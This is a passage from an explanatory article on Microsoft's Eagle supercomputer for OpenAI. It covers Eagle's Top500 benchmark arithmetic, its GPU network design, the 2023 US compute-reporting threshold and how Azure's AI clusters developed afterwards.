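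The new cooling uses somewhat more electricity because machines do work that evaporation did before, according to Techstrong IT's *Microsoft moves ahead with zero water data centers in West Des Moines*. Trellis, a sustainability news site, reports that Microsoft has no current plans to install it in existing data centres. The older buildings in West Des Moines will therefore keep using water on hot days.

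## Eagle: the part of an OpenAI machine that ranked third in November 2023

Microsoft never submitted a Top500 result for the first two machines it built for OpenAI, but it submitted one for the third while it was still under construction. The entry, called Eagle, covered 14,400 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the successors to the A100, in 1,800 servers. It ranked third in November 2023, the highest place a cloud system had reached. Azure's previous best was Voyager's tenth place.

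TOP500 lists Eagle with an Rmax of 561.2 petaflop/s and an Rpeak of 846.84, an efficiency of 66%. The Rmax works out to 39 teraflop/s per GPU, nearly three times what each of Voyager's A100s achieved. TOP500's *Highlights* (2023) reports that Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, ranked second with 585 petaflop/s, using half of its hardware. At the same speed per GPU, Eagle would have needed about 80 more servers to overtake Aurora.

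### The HPL run

HPL solves its equations by elimination, much as one would by hand. The GPUs hold the matrix (the table of the equations' coefficients) in small blocks. At each step, some of the GPUs process a strip of columns and send the result to the others, which use it to update the rest of the matrix. The part left to process shrinks with every step, and when none remains, the program works backwards to find the unknowns.

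Eagle's matrix had 11,796,480 rows and as many columns, so the run took about:

⅔ × 11,796,480³ ≈ 1.094 × 10²¹ operations

1.094 × 10²¹ ÷ (561.2 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 1,950 seconds

That is 32 and a half minutes, and Lockwood gives the same figure.

The matrix was about as large as the GPUs' memory could hold. At 8 bytes per number, it took up 1.11 petabytes, or 77 of the 80 gigabytes on each H100 GPU. Engineers fill the memory because GPUs spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data when the matrix is larger. The arithmetic grows with the cube of the matrix's side, while the data that the GPUs exchange grows only with the square.

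Microsoft's benchmarking team had only three days with the system before customers got it, according to a social media post reported in ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Eagle is a Paradigm Shifting Cloud Supercomputer* (2023). That was enough time for many half-hour runs, and the team may have needed several. If each network link lasts five years on average, as Patel and Nishball assume, one of 14,400 fails about every three hours, so a half-hour run has roughly a one in six chance of losing one. A training run has to survive such failures for months, which HPL does not test.

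TOP500 credits Eagle with 2,073,600 "cores". As with Voyager, the total includes the GPUs' processing units, which The Next Platform (2025) calls streaming multiprocessors. Each Eagle server has two 48-core Intel processors, and each H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors:

1,800 × 96 + 14,400 × 132 = 172,800 + 1,900,800 = 2,073,600

The November 2023 list gave only 1,123,200 cores. That total counts 66 units per GPU, probably because someone counted the multiprocessors in pairs, as Nvidia groups them on the chip. The number later nearly doubled, but the hardware and the score stayed the same.

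TOP500 gives no power figure for Eagle. Nvidia rates its own server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 1,800 similar servers would draw up to about 18 megawatts, not counting cooling. Frontier, then first on the list, drew 22.7 megawatts and was about twice as fast.

### Why the score says little about AI training

At FP16, an H100 has a peak speed of about 989 teraflop/s. (Nvidia also advertises twice that, but only for matrices in which half the numbers are zero, which training rarely uses.) The whole slice could therefore reach:

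14,400 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.42 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or 14.2 exaflop/s

Eagle's FP16 peak is 25 times its HPL score and nearly twice the peak of 25,000 A100s, the usual estimate for the whole GPT-4 machine. At the 40% utilisation that Patel and Nishball give for good H100 runs, Eagle could have repeated GPT-3's training in about 15 hours and GPT-4's in about 44 days.

Multiplying every HPL score by 25 would not give reliable AI speeds, because the factor differs widely between machines. TOP500 also publishes results for HPL-MxP, a version of the benchmark that does most of its calculations at low precision and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. In June 2026 the Chinese machine LineShine, which has no GPUs, was 3.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL, while SoftBank's CHIE-4 was 24.4 times as fast (TOP500, 2026). Two machines with the same HPL score could therefore differ almost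 sevenfold at low precision.

Japan's Fugaku, which ranked fourth behind Eagle in November 2023, also runs on CPUs alone. Its HPL score was 79% of Eagle's, but it reached only 2 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, which Eagle would have exceeded at 15% of its FP16 peak. Microsoft presumably did not submit an HPL-MxP result for Eagle, since the machine is not among the top five results that TOP500 published that month, and fifth place took only 1.4 exaflop/s.

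MLPerf Training, a set of tests that time the training of real AI models, is a better guide than the Top500. ServeTheHome noted that part of the Azure machine competed closely in those tests with Eos, Nvidia's own H100 supercomputer. On the Top500, Eos ranked ninth with less than a quarter of Eagle's score, because an entry covers only as much of a machine as its owner chose to run. The core count listed for Eos corresponds to 3,328 GPUs, whereas Nvidia used 10,752 for MLPerf.

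### Who could use it

ServeTheHome wrote that the "coolest part" of Eagle was that customers could pay to use it, unlike a machine in a national laboratory. At Build in May 2024, however, Russinovich said that Microsoft was building the machine to train OpenAI's next models, and that the Top500 run had used "just a piece of that supercomputer that we were bringing online", according to Lockwood's transcript. He said again in a Microsoft video that month that the company had built the system "to train OpenAI's next generation of large models".

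Russinovich's account is more reliable because he heads Azure's technology and states the machine's purpose. It can also explain the other account. TOP500 lists Eagle as a "Microsoft NDv5" system, and Azure rented NDv5 servers to the public in smaller numbers, much as it did with the chips of the 2020 machine. OpenAI was therefore most likely the customer that received the system after the three days of benchmarking.

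The size and location of the complete machine are not public. Russinovich called Eagle a "tiny fraction" of it in one talk and "just a fraction of the ultimate scale" in the video. The complete machine could therefore be several times Eagle's size or much larger.

### A third layer of switches

Eagle also needed a larger network than Azure's ordinary GPU clusters. Such networks are usually fat trees, in which the GPUs connect to a bottom layer of switches and those switches connect to one or more layers above. An InfiniBand switch of the H100 generation has 64 ports, each carrying 400 gigabits per second. For every GPU to reach every other at full speed, a bottom switch can use 32 ports for GPUs and needs the other 32 for links upwards. A switch in the second layer can connect to 64 bottom switches. Two layers therefore have room for 64 × 32 = 2,048 GPUs, so Eagle's 14,400 GPUs needed a third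 layer, which raises the limit to 65,536.

At Build, Russinovich said the InfiniBand networks of Azure's public clusters spanned 1,000 to 2,000 servers, or "10,000 - 20,000 GPUs". Lockwood believes Russinovich misspoke and meant 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs. The switch arithmetic supports this, because two layers of switches can connect almost exactly 2,000 GPUs. A third layer costs extra and is only worth having for large training runs. Most other customers want GPUs for inference, which means running a finished model, and each copy of a model needs far fewer GPUs.

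Russinovich may have made the same mistake when he said the network of OpenAI's machine covered "tens of thousands of servers". Even 10,000 servers would contain 80,000 GPUs, more than three network layers can connect at full speed. Microsoft could have added a fourth layer or accepted slower links between distant parts of the cluster, but it seems more likely that he meant tens of thousands of GPUs. In that case, Eagle may have been at least a fifth of the machine, and "tiny fraction" was an exaggeration.

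### The reporting threshold of October 2023

About two weeks before Eagle appeared on the list, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required owners of very large computing clusters to report them to the US government. Until officials settled on a better definition, the order applied to clusters that met three conditions:

- The machines were in a single data centre.
- Links of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them.
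- In theory, they could perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

The owner had to report the cluster's location and computing power. A separate rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4.

Eagle's links were fast enough, but at FP16 the slice reached only 14% of the speed threshold, which would have taken about 101,000 H100s to meet. The order did not specify a precision, and an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers also use for training. At 8-bit precision, 51,000 H100s would have been enough, and the slice would have reached 28% of the threshold.

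It is harder to tell whether the complete machine met the threshold. With 60,000 H100s, for example, it would have been above the threshold at 8-bit precision and below it at 16-bit. It is not public whether Microsoft reported the machine. President Donald Trump revoked the order, including the reporting requirement, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

### The whale and the thirty Eagles

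Scott, who did not want to give numbers at Build 2024, compared the three machines to sea animals. The system that trained GPT-3 was a shark, the one that trained GPT-4 was an orca, and the one Microsoft had just deployed was a whale. Eagle was likely an early part of the whale. Data Center Dynamics identified it as the orca, which cannot be right because Scott said Microsoft had delivered the orca in 2022, a year before Eagle appeared.

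Scott's animal comparison is no use for estimating GPU counts, because length and weight give very different results. Data Center Dynamics points out that an orca is about twice as long as a great white shark and three times as heavy, while a blue whale is more than twice as long as an orca and 25 times as heavy. If the orca system had 25,000 GPUs, the whale system would have had somewhat more than 50,000 going by length, or 625,000 going by weight. Scott could also have been thinking of computing speed, which grows faster than the number of GPUs because each new chip is faster than the last.

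Russinovich said Microsoft was now "deploying the equivalent of five of those supercomputers every single month". Five Eagles would have 72,000 H100s. One of his slides showed a total of "30x supercomputers" by May 2024, which Lockwood explains as five a month for the six months since November. That would be 432,000 H100s, or other chips of equal capacity.

The GPUs went to data centres across Azure and served many purposes, so the thirtyfold increase does not mean that OpenAI's machine grew by that much. Data Center Dynamics also reads the remark as being about Azure as a whole. Russinovich did expect larger single machines. Lockwood's *azure supercomputers* quotes him as saying that Microsoft was "already on to the next one" and was designing another after that, each several times larger.

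### Azure after Eagle

In October 2025 Microsoft announced a new cluster for OpenAI with the GB300, a later Nvidia design. Microsoft (2025) describes it as having "more than 4,600 NVIDIA GB300 NVL72". This is slightly garbled, because an NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs. It probably means 4,608 GPUs in 64 racks, the figures Lockwood gives.

The cluster has a third as many GPUs as Eagle, but faster links between them. Inside a rack, the 72 GPUs exchange data at a combined 130 terabytes per second. Each GPU also has an 800-gigabit connection to the other racks, twice the speed of Eagle's. The switches add up the GPUs' corrections in transit, which, according to Microsoft, doubles the effective bandwidth. A rack has 37 terabytes of fast memory, enough for ten copies of GPT-4's estimated parameters at 16 bits each. When OpenAI trained GPT-4, it probably spread one copy over 120 A100s.

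Microsoft called the cluster the first of many and planned to install hundreds of thousands of such GPUs worldwide. Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, said it would help OpenAI "to serve multitrillion-parameter models", which suggests that answering users' requests was at least as important as training. Microsoft has also announced a single supercomputer for its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, with "hundreds of thousands" of GB200s, the model before the GB300.

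By then OpenAI no longer depended on Azure alone. The 2019 deal had made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025, when OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, Microsoft gave up that exclusivity in return for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft chose not to supply it. An October 2025 agreement ended that right. In exchange, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, several hundred times the price Guthrie had hinted at for the GPT-4 machine.

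### Down the list on the same score

Microsoft has not submitted a larger run since 2023, and Eagle has fallen from third place to seventh, according to TOP500's *Microsoft Azure*. Eagle fell to fourth in November 2024, when El Capitan in California passed it, and to fifth in June 2025, when Germany's JUPITER Booster did. In June 2026 LineShine entered in first place and HPC7 in sixth. HPC7 beat Eagle by less than 2%. It belongs to Eni, the oil company whose HPC5 had much the same chips as OpenAI's first machine.

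Eagle still ranked seventh in November 2026, on a list with only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). The list's organisers think growth has moved to AI data centres, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). A Chinese news report, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity now equals more than 15 million H100s. Eagle provides about a thousandth of that capacity.

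Owners of AI clusters also have less and less reason to run HPL, because Nvidia has cut back FP64 on its newest AI chips. A GB300 GPU peaks at little more than 1 teraflop/s at FP64, compared with 67 for an H100, but reaches about 2.5 petaflop/s at FP16. The GPUs in OpenAI's 2025 cluster therefore have about 80% of Eagle's peak speed at FP16. At FP64 they peak at roughly 6 petaflop/s, which is about 1% of Eagle's HPL score and not far above the 2.86 petaflop/s scored by the last machine on the November 2026 list.
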